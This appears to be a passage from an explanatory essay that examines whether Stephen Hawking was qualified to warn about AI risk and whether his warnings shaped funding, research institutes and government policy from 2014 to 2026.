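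Hawking was partly within his field, because whether the laws of physics allow a computer better than a brain is a question for physicists. Three of the four people who wrote the joint article were physicists. Hawking was outside his field when he talked about machines' goals, or about computers overtaking humans within a century.

Ballantyne considers three excuses that a trespasser might offer for being confident anyway:

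- *The other field has no relevant evidence or skills.* An astronomer can say this about astrology. Hawking couldn't say it about AI research.
- *My own field settles the question.* Physics might establish that a superhuman machine is possible, which supports Hawking's "could". It says nothing about how likely people are to build one or lose control of it.
- *My skills carry over.* Hawking's admirers would probably have relied on this one, since he was obviously very clever.

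Ballantyne thinks that skills carry over to new tasks less often than clever people expect. In a 1941 experiment in Cincinnati, schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, boys who had first learned how water bends light needed fewer shots, because the new task had the same structure as the old one. In another study, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about warfare. Hawking's use of Moore's law may be another example of a skill that didn't carry over. Physicists are used to exponential curves, but Chalmers had noted that hardware was a poor guide to progress in AI.

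Ballantyne nevertheless suspects that people have to trespass to answer most important questions, and suggests that they should never do it alone. He compares this to an easement, a legal right to cross someone else's land. You have better grounds for your answer if a colleague from the other field has tested it and thinks it is right. He is also much more relaxed about people looking into a question than about their holding a confident opinion on it.

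The joint article of 2014 meets this standard well, since Russell co-wrote it and it mainly asked for more research. The BBC interview is a harder case, because Hawking answered alone and without qualification. But Russell had endorsed most of what Hawking said, including that a machine could keep redesigning itself and that AI might be the last event in human history.

Ballantyne admits that an outsider with an easement may not be able to tell whether a colleague represents the field, or know what to do if other qualified people disagree with that colleague. Brooks, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun disagreed with Russell. Hawking could reasonably trust Russell enough to think the danger real. He would have needed more than one ally to tell the public that AI researchers agreed, but he never made that claim.

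Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassers can appeal to relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. They add that a trespasser must know how and to whom to defer, by which they mean taking the experts' opinions and the shape of the debate very seriously, not simply obeying the experts. Hawking did this on Reddit but not in his interviews. In the answers that John Oliver and the BBC broadcast or printed, he didn't mention that many AI researchers thought he was wrong.

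Short answers also make it hard for the audience to judge the speaker. The Prindle Institute (2023), an ethics centre, points out that when experts don't explain their reasoning, other people can't easily tell a real expert from someone speaking outside their field. Its example is James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, who was asked about the danger of AI and replied that he had warned everyone in 1984. Unlike Cameron, Hawking gave a little reasoning when he told the BBC that AI could redesign itself faster than humans evolve, but not enough for anyone to assess.

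Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* criticises Ballantyne and raises the more basic problem of who gets to draw the boundaries between fields. If only people who build AI count as experts on its future, Hawking was trespassing and Ng wasn't. But building a speech recogniser doesn't teach anyone how governments will behave in forty years. The AI researchers who told the public not to worry were forecasting technology and politics, and they had no more training in that kind of forecasting than Hawking did.

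### How Hawking got his authority

People listened to Hawking on AI for reasons other than his knowledge of the subject, and three books about him help to explain where his authority came from. One is *Hawking Incorporated* (2012), for which the anthropologist Hélène Mialet studied the students, assistants and machines around him. She argues that the image of a solitary mind depended on a network of people who helped him calculate, write, travel and deal with the press. His warnings about AI fit her description unusually well. Much of their wording came from a jointly written article and from letters by other people, but the public heard all of it in his famous synthetic voice.

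Declan Fahy, a scholar of science communication, includes Hawking in *The New Celebrity Scientists* (2015), a study of how fame lets scientists influence public life beyond their research. In *Hawking Hawking* (2021), the science writer Charles Seife is much more critical. He argues that Hawking actively marketed his own image and that the public ranked him higher among physicists than physicists did. If Seife is right, the public overrated Hawking's authority even in physics and then extended it to AI. This criticism bears more on the public's judgment than on the warning itself, since greater ability in physics would not have given Hawking more knowledge of neural networks.

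### Galanos and the "expanding experts"

*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) is the most direct scholarly case that people like Hawking had too much influence. Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, calls them "expanding experts", people whose expertise in their own fields is undeniable but whose knowledge of AI is questionable. Galanos uses a chronology of the public warnings from 2014 to 2018 to show how prestigious commentators built up the picture of AI as a threat to human existence through statements in the press. Galanos then traces their impact on government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and finds that AI experts were largely absent from the debate.

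Galanos recommends that governments include AI experts when they make AI policy, and calls for research into the networks that connect the famous commentators, the origins and purposes of the new institutes that study the future and its risks, and the long-run effect of all this on AI research. The networks were worth asking about because Hawking sat on the boards of two such institutes and opened a third, and Nick Bostrom had links to several.

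*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), the doctoral thesis that grew out of the same work, lists Hawking with Musk, Bill Gates and Max Tegmark as a source of the warnings. Galanos writes that these followed Bostrom's bestseller and entrenched the picture of AI as a threat to human existence, though the joint article came out before the book. The policy documents include three reports that official bodies in Britain, the EU and the US published in October 2016. The reports differed in approach, but Galanos was surprised that the people who drafted them had all consulted few AI specialists. Galanos also sees evidence that public commentators with little or no expertise in AI influenced the reports. According to the thesis, proposals for regulating AI and robots that year often cited Hawking by name.

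The warnings came before the reports, but that doesn't prove that they caused them. Other researchers whom Galanos cites thought that the three bodies had probably worked independently, and that all three were responding to the revival of AI itself. Galanos suspected that some hidden factor also played a part. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, seven months before the reports, is an obvious candidate for part of it. The citations of Hawking are better evidence of his influence than the dates, because they show that the drafters knew what he had said. But officials often add a famous name to a document they would have written anyway. To find out whether he changed anything, someone would have to compare drafts or interview the officials.

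AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* also casts some doubt on the claim that the warnings were influential. The group, which campaigns about the effects of automated systems, found no mention of societal collapse among the AI risks in US government documents from 2016. The warnings may therefore have helped draw officials' attention to AI without persuading them that it could cause human extinction.

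Galanos's finding that experts were absent depends on who counts as an expert. The thesis uses "AI specialists" only for people who program and build AI systems, and few of the loudest voices fit that definition. But anyone who collects statements by prestigious outsiders will find few specialists among them. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) gives another chronology, which describes the April 2014 article as the work of three well-known physicists and an AI expert, Russell, and as having drawn much attention to the issue. Leading AI researchers also signed the research letter nine months later. Galanos also too readily classifies Hawking's balanced speech at the Leverhulme Centre as a warning of a catastrophic future.

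The thesis includes interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly from 2017 to 2019, which complicate the claim that outsiders had pushed experts aside. Many of the specialists complained that hype led people to expect or fear more than researchers could deliver, but many also admitted exaggerating a little themselves to get funding. They agreed that specialists had too little say in AI policy, but showed little desire to help make it. If AI researchers didn't want to talk to politicians and Hawking did, he isn't solely to blame for their absence.

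It also wasn't always clear in those years who worked in AI. Galanos notes that Geoffrey Hinton's co-written 1986 paper on training neural networks didn't mention AI, and neither did the 2009 papers that introduced the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures. Both were essential to the boom that began in 2012. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos explains that neural network researchers had avoided the label, partly because they feared raising unrealistic expectations. An official who wanted to consult "AI experts" ten years before the boom could easily have missed the people who would transform the field.

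### What AI researchers already thought

Hawking's best defence is that he was passing on other people's work. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, begins its history of the worry about AI with Alan Turing, which makes the worry about as old as computer science. A science journalist doesn't need to be a doctor to report a medical finding, though a good one would also report what other doctors think of it.

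Some AI scientists shared the concern. In December 2014, within weeks of the BBC interview, Luke Muehlhauser, the head of MIRI, summarised a recent survey of the most cited living AI scientists in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. They strongly expected that AI able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person would arrive this century, and that superintelligence would follow within a few decades. On average, they put the probability of an outcome that was good on balance for humanity at 40 per cent, and that of an existential catastrophe at 8 per cent.

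Eight per cent is an average, so a typical AI scientist may not have given that answer. If 80 out of 100 scientists said 2 per cent and the other 20 said 32 per cent, the average would also be 8. Nick Bostrom, who produced the survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, with Vincent Müller, had a strong view on the subject. In a 2019 talk, *AI hype and experts*, Galanos said the data behind Bostrom's book were suspicious in terms of expertise. That complaint is hard to make about the most cited scientists in the field. Their ability to forecast is easier to doubt, and Muehlhauser doubted it because building practical AI systems doesn't make anyone an expert on the distant future.

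In May 2015 Krakovna recommended another source, the blogger Scott Alexander's review of what prominent AI researchers had said. Alexander included only highly cited professors and respected industry scientists, and only if they had made several strong statements in support of a near-term singularity or extreme risk. His list therefore shows that some eminent AI researchers held such views, but not how common those views were.

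The fact that some AI researchers shared Hawking's concern may have been enough to justify a call for research. Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. An airline wouldn't fly a plane if a few good engineers gave it an 8 per cent chance of crashing, even if most engineers thought it was fine. By Price's rule, Hawking didn't need to show that most AI researchers agreed with him. The people who wanted everyone to ignore him needed to show that the chance of disaster was tiny, and his being a physicist wasn't evidence of that.

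### When the warnings came from inside

Galanos compares Hawking's line about AI being the best or worst thing to happen to humanity with a similar prediction made in 1950 by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener was warning about his own field, but by 2014 the best-known warnings came from outsiders. Since 2023 they have come from insiders again.

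In May 2023 Hinton and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several insiders' estimates. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Even Schmidt changed sides, with Business Insider reporting in 2023 that he thought AI posed an "existential risk".

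In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories did not necessarily expect extinction, but they can't be dismissed as people who don't know how AI is made.

Critics have therefore had to find a different objection. AlgorithmWatch accuses the industry of using existential risk to draw attention away from the harm its products already do. Others now object that technical people receive too much deference, whereas Galanos had complained that they received too little. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) observes that policymakers have often deferred to a community of computer scientists, technology leaders and think-tank researchers. A commentary from the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University,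 describes uncertain senators at a 2023 hearing who looked to three computer scientists for solutions. Knowing how to build a system doesn't tell anyone how to regulate it, so Hinton is a trespasser in Ballantyne's sense when he talks about politics, just as Hawking was when he talked about software.

The insiders don't agree either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 per cent, with LeCun, who puts it at practically zero. The same survey found that many AI experts had encountered few of the basic ideas in AI safety. In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, who all work in or close to AI, think that the focus on extinction could keep people from dealing with AI's present dangers. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, whom Galanos quotes,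 was less worried about machines taking over than about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance" among the people who build them. An AI researcher's credentials are therefore a reason to listen, but people who rely on experts still have to decide which experts to trust.

The later warnings refute one version of the objection to Hawking, that only somebody ignorant of AI could believe what he believed. They don't show that he had good grounds for it in 2014, because Hinton was responding in 2023 to systems that hadn't existed then. Ballantyne would add that trespassers who reach the truth without the evidence or skills to judge it have been lucky, and that being right doesn't make them experts. But Hawking had Russell's and Omohundro's reasoning to go on, which was enough to justify telling people that the danger was possible and needed study. He had no better idea how likely it was than anyone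 else who had read the same papers, and he never gave a figure.

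## Whether the warnings moved money, institutions and policy

Hawking called for more research on the risks of AI in April 2014. Nine months later Elon Musk pledged $10 million for such research, and in October 2016 Hawking opened a £10 million research centre in Cambridge. However, other people did most of the work to secure this funding, and the officials who considered such warnings in those years mostly decided that superintelligence did not need action yet.

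### Musk's $10 million

In early January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Musk attended, and the organisers circulated the research letter that Hawking also signed. The institute published the letter about a week later and announced Musk's gift on 15 January.

*Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes Musk's reason for the donation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money. That reason depends on the AI researchers having signed the letter, and would still stand without Hawking's signature.

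Musk also needed little persuading. He was already an adviser to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as CSER (2015) mentioned when it welcomed the gift. He had warned about AI in public in the summer and autumn of 2014, so Hawking's BBC interview that December can't have converted him. The joint article came out before those warnings, and Musk may well have read it, but Bostrom's book was the work he recommended to his followers.

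The institute's founders seem to have mattered most. Musk had the money and was already worried. Max Tegmark and his colleagues brought him together with AI researchers, gave the researchers a letter they were willing to sign, and offered to run a grant programme. Hawking was more useful afterwards, in publicity. Engadget's article *Future of Life Institute* reported that Musk was paying to keep AI "from going full Skynet", and assured readers that Musk wasn't an outlier because Hawking was terrified too.

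The institute invited proposals in the first half of 2015 and planned to spend about $6 million of the gift on them. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had just made AI risk one of its priorities, thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded and added $1,186,000. Nearly 300 applicants competed, and 37 projects won funding. Some winners wanted to teach machines to learn people's preferences by observing how people behave. Others studied how AI systems could explain their decisions, how AI would affect the economy, and how to keep weapons under human control.

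According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), £1 million went to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and to CSER. That was roughly a fifth of the round. Hawking advised both CSER and the institute that awarded the grants, and Stuart Russell, another of that institute's advisers, led one of the winning projects. Overlaps like these would have been hard to avoid in such a small field. Open Philanthropy attended the panel's final meeting and thought the panel based its decisions on the quality of the proposals.

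Open Philanthropy described the round as the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on the subject, which is close to what Hawking and his co-authors had asked for. But deep learning, which became the basis of the systems that people now worry about, was under-represented among the winners, possibly because small budgets and long application forms had led some strong groups to withdraw.

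### The centre in Cambridge

The University of Cambridge announced the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in December 2015, ten months before Hawking spoke at its opening. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, funded it with a £10 million grant, which was worth more than Musk's gift at the exchange rate of the time. Cambridge led the centre, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Huw Price, who had co-founded CSER, was its academic director, and the philosopher Stephen Cave became its executive director.

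The trust had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking", according to the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence*. That phrase could apply to almost any subject, so the applicants apparently chose AI themselves. The university developed the winning proposal with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, who said the new centre would build on CSER's work and place it in a broader context.

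The university's announcement credits Russell with saying that human-level AI would be "the biggest event in human history", a line from his joint article with Hawking that newspapers usually attributed to Hawking. It then presents Hawking as agreeing that such AI is likely to be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Hawking had written that sentence on Reddit two months earlier, so he may not have supplied anything new for the announcement.

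Hawking's speech at the opening of the Cambridge centre publicised a decision that other people had already made. The grant was nearly a year old by then, and the opening was already news. Arnstein (2016) had published the main lines of the speech the day before in *Ambitious new centre launches at University of Cambridge*.

Near the end Hawking recalled the 2014 call for research and added, "I am very glad that someone was listening to me!" The line was partly a joke and partly true, since a charity had paid for the research. But the people who applied for the money already supported such work before Hawking called for it. Price had been making the case for it since 2012, before Hawking had written about it, and CSER already had Hawking as an adviser.

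Hawking may still have helped. A trustee who had read his warnings about AI in the newspapers could have found the proposal less eccentric than it would have seemed in 2012. The public announcements don't show whether this happened, but the trust's own assessments of the application might.

The centre's programme was also much wider than Hawking's warnings. Its researchers began with seven projects, on subjects such as autonomous weapons, responsible innovation and the transparency of algorithms. At the launch, the AI pioneer Margaret Boden also warned of grave dangers. Hawking feared that machines would become too capable, but the University of Cambridge quotes Boden as tracing the dangers to AI's limitations and people's uncritical use of it.

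### Four official documents

British MPs and the White House both published major reports on AI on 12 October 2016, a week before the Cambridge launch. The European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics in February 2017, and the House of Lords published a long report on AI in April 2018.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) quotes a warning from "Professor Stephen Hawking and others" that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". The word "ever" shows that the MPs took the quotation from the Huffington Post version of the joint article, though their footnote dates it to June 2014 instead of April. Only the footnote names the others, who include Russell.

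The quotation comes in the introduction, in a paragraph on whether human-like AI is possible. The MPs' conclusions are about testing AI systems, making their decisions transparent, reducing bias, and working out who is accountable when they fail. The MPs thought it was too soon for regulations covering the whole field.

Hawking didn't prompt the inquiry, either. The committee says it took up the subject after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The MPs started work in March 2016, the month AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and their report discusses that match at some length.

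The institutes around Hawking probably influenced the committee more than his sentence did. CSER, the Future of Life Institute and two Oxford groups submitted joint evidence proposing a commission like Mary Warnock's, which examined the ethics of IVF in the 1980s. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute was one of only 12 people who testified in person. The committee's main recommendation on governance was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Nesta, an innovation charity, had called for something similar that February, so the recommendation can't be credited to the institutes alone.

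*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 report by the White House's National Science and Technology Council, describes the intelligence explosion and the possibility of human extinction. It adds that "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders" have highlighted these fears. It doesn't name the leaders, and the description fits Musk or Bill Gates better than Hawking, a physicist.

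The officials concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprinted the passage eight days later. The officials argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with present security, privacy and safety problems and pay for research on longer-term ones.

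This was a reasonable position in 2016, when the officials thought human-level AI very unlikely within 20 years. Research and better testing are worth having whether or not the fears are right. But the same argument doesn't justify expensive measures that make sense only if the fears are right, such as stopping companies from building more capable systems. Hawking never asked for a general halt to AI research, so he and the White House were closer on remedies than their language suggests.

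Both the MPs and the White House did take AI safety research seriously. Each cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on practical difficulties such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase to finish faster. The White House quoted the paper's list of problems almost in full. Officials had more use for a list of engineering problems than for a warning about extinction. Musk's money may not have paid for any of the paper, but two of its authors had been involved in the Future of Life Institute's grant round: Paul Christiano had led a project, and Dario Amodei, the first author, had helped Open Philanthropy review the applications.

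The European Parliament came closest to adopting Hawking's language. In a draft of May 2016, its legal affairs committee raised the possibility that AI could surpass human intellect within a few decades and threaten people's control of their own destiny and even the survival of the species. When the parliament passed the resolution on 16 February 2017, it kept only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellect in the long term. The resolution mentions Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague but not Hawking, and most of it is about who should pay when a robot causes damage. Hawking mentions the parliament's work in his last book.

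The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence ordered its report, *AI in the UK*, to be printed on 13 March 2018, the day before Hawking died. In the summary, which doesn't name him, the committee wrote that many hopes and fears about AI are "out of kilter with reality". It had discussed superintelligent machines, but thought the real risks and opportunities were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". It opposed AI-specific regulation for the time being, but recommended that the government convene a global summit on norms for AI.

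| Document | Hawking | Superintelligence | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, Oct 2016 | Quoted in the introduction | Possible, but disputed | A standing commission on AI |
| National Science and Technology Council, Oct 2016 | Not named in the passage on superintelligence | Little impact on current policy | Research, monitoring, adapting existing rules |
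| European Parliament, Feb 2017 | Not named | Possible in the long term | Rules on liability for robots |
| House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, Apr 2018 | Not named in the summary | Set aside for "mundane" risks | Ethical principles, skills, a global summit |

The warnings may still have had an effect. Officials rarely rebut an idea nobody has raised with them, so someone had evidently made superintelligence prominent enough to need an answer, even though officials then rejected the concern or deferred it.

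In the weeks after Hawking's death, two commentators used his name to argue with the Lords or to introduce their report. The day after the report came out, *Artificial intelligence*, by the London think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, asked what sort of fantasist would fear superintelligent machines and answered by naming Hawking, Musk and Gates. A month later SCL's *AI* (2018), an article for technology lawyers, opened with Musk and Hawking and misquoted Hawking's famous sentence as a warning about "full artificial future intelligence".

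### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The weapons letter of July 2015 is the fairest test of Hawking's effect on policy because its signatories asked governments for a specific measure, a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

The more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers who signed the letter with Hawking and Musk joined a debate that was already under way. Countries had begun informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014, under a UN convention that restricts particularly inhumane arms. Britain's position did not visibly change after the letter. In April 2015 The Guardian reported that the government opposed an international ban. In November, four months after the letter, British diplomats told the other countries that they were "not convinced of the value of creating additional guidelines or legislation", according to the House of Commons Science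 and Technology Committee.

The American position barely changed either. Since 2012 the Pentagon had required senior officials to approve any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, once before formal development and again before use. The rule neither bans nor encourages such weapons. In its 2016 report, the National Science and Technology Council called "meaningful human control" an undefined term and recommended that the government finish writing a single policy. The complaint was fair, and Hawking himself asked in Beijing the following year how a ban should define autonomy.

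In December 2016 the countries in the UN talks on autonomous weapons set up a formal group of experts, and in 2019 they agreed on eleven nonbinding guiding principles. The countries decide by consensus, so a few military powers can block a treaty. In the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, 152 countries voted in December 2023 for a resolution calling the problem urgent, and four voted against. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but governments were still discussing draft wording when that year began.

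The campaign has therefore won a great deal of support but has not secured a ban. Hawking's signature could help get a letter into the newspapers, but the countries that resisted a treaty wanted to keep their military options open, and a physicist's opinion did little to change that.

### Later appeals and their signatories

The Future of Life Institute continued to recruit well-known signatories after Hawking's death. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Russell and Yoshua Bengio. The organisers wanted the laboratories to use the time to agree on shared safety rules, and governments to impose the pause if companies refused, but neither happened.

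Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues answered that the letter focused on hypothetical minds and ignored the people AI companies were already harming. Musk, who signed it, also stood to gain if his competitors stopped work, because he had set up his own AI company, xAI, that same month. Hawking had no such commercial interest in his warnings, apart from selling books.

In October 2025 the institute published a one-sentence call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the entrepreneur Richard Branson, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The organisers hoped to show that the worry had spread well beyond computer science and across party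 lines. Critics replied that nobody can prove a machine safe before it is built, so the ban might never end, and that enforcing it worldwide would require an alarming amount of power.

These signatories played a different role from Hawking's. In 2014 few AI researchers were widely known, and he could draw public attention to the subject in a way they couldn't. By 2025 Hinton had a Nobel Prize and was famous for his own warnings. An actor's name could interest people who don't follow technology news, but it added nothing to the case that AI was dangerous.

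British politicians seem to prefer citing insiders. Hansard (2026), Parliament's official record, shows that speakers in a House of Lords debate on superintelligence on 8 January 2026 cited Hinton, executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the head of MI5. Lord Goldsmith named Musk and Wozniak as signatories of the 2023 letter and said that such people "cannot be dismissed as Luddites or technophobes". Ten years earlier, a Washington think tank had given its Luddite Award to "alarmists" such as Hawking and Musk.

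None of the first eight speakers mentioned Hawking or any of the actors. Lord Fairfax, who had called the debate, credited his lifelong interest in the subject to the Oxford astrophysicist who wrote *The Silicon Idol*, which he had read in his youth.

Fairfax, who had help with his speech from the campaign group ControlAI, wanted much more than Hawking ever did. He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and champion an international ban. Goldsmith suggested controlling access to the most advanced chips and asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do. The White House's 2016 argument doesn't apply to costly measures like these.

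Other peers were less persuaded. Baroness Bennett thought there was a lot of hype about human-level AI and worried more about power cuts and damaged undersea cables. Baroness Kidron argued that AI will escape control because people have built systems "in which no one is responsible", not because it suddenly becomes clever.

Ministers no longer describe the danger as the Lords committee did in 2018. According to the House of Lords Library, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, has said that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". The Lords already had access to Hawking's warnings in 2018, so those warnings can't by themselves explain the change. ChatGPT's release and the warnings from people who build AI both came in between. The law has changed much less than ministers' language, and Britain still has no legislation specific to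 AI.
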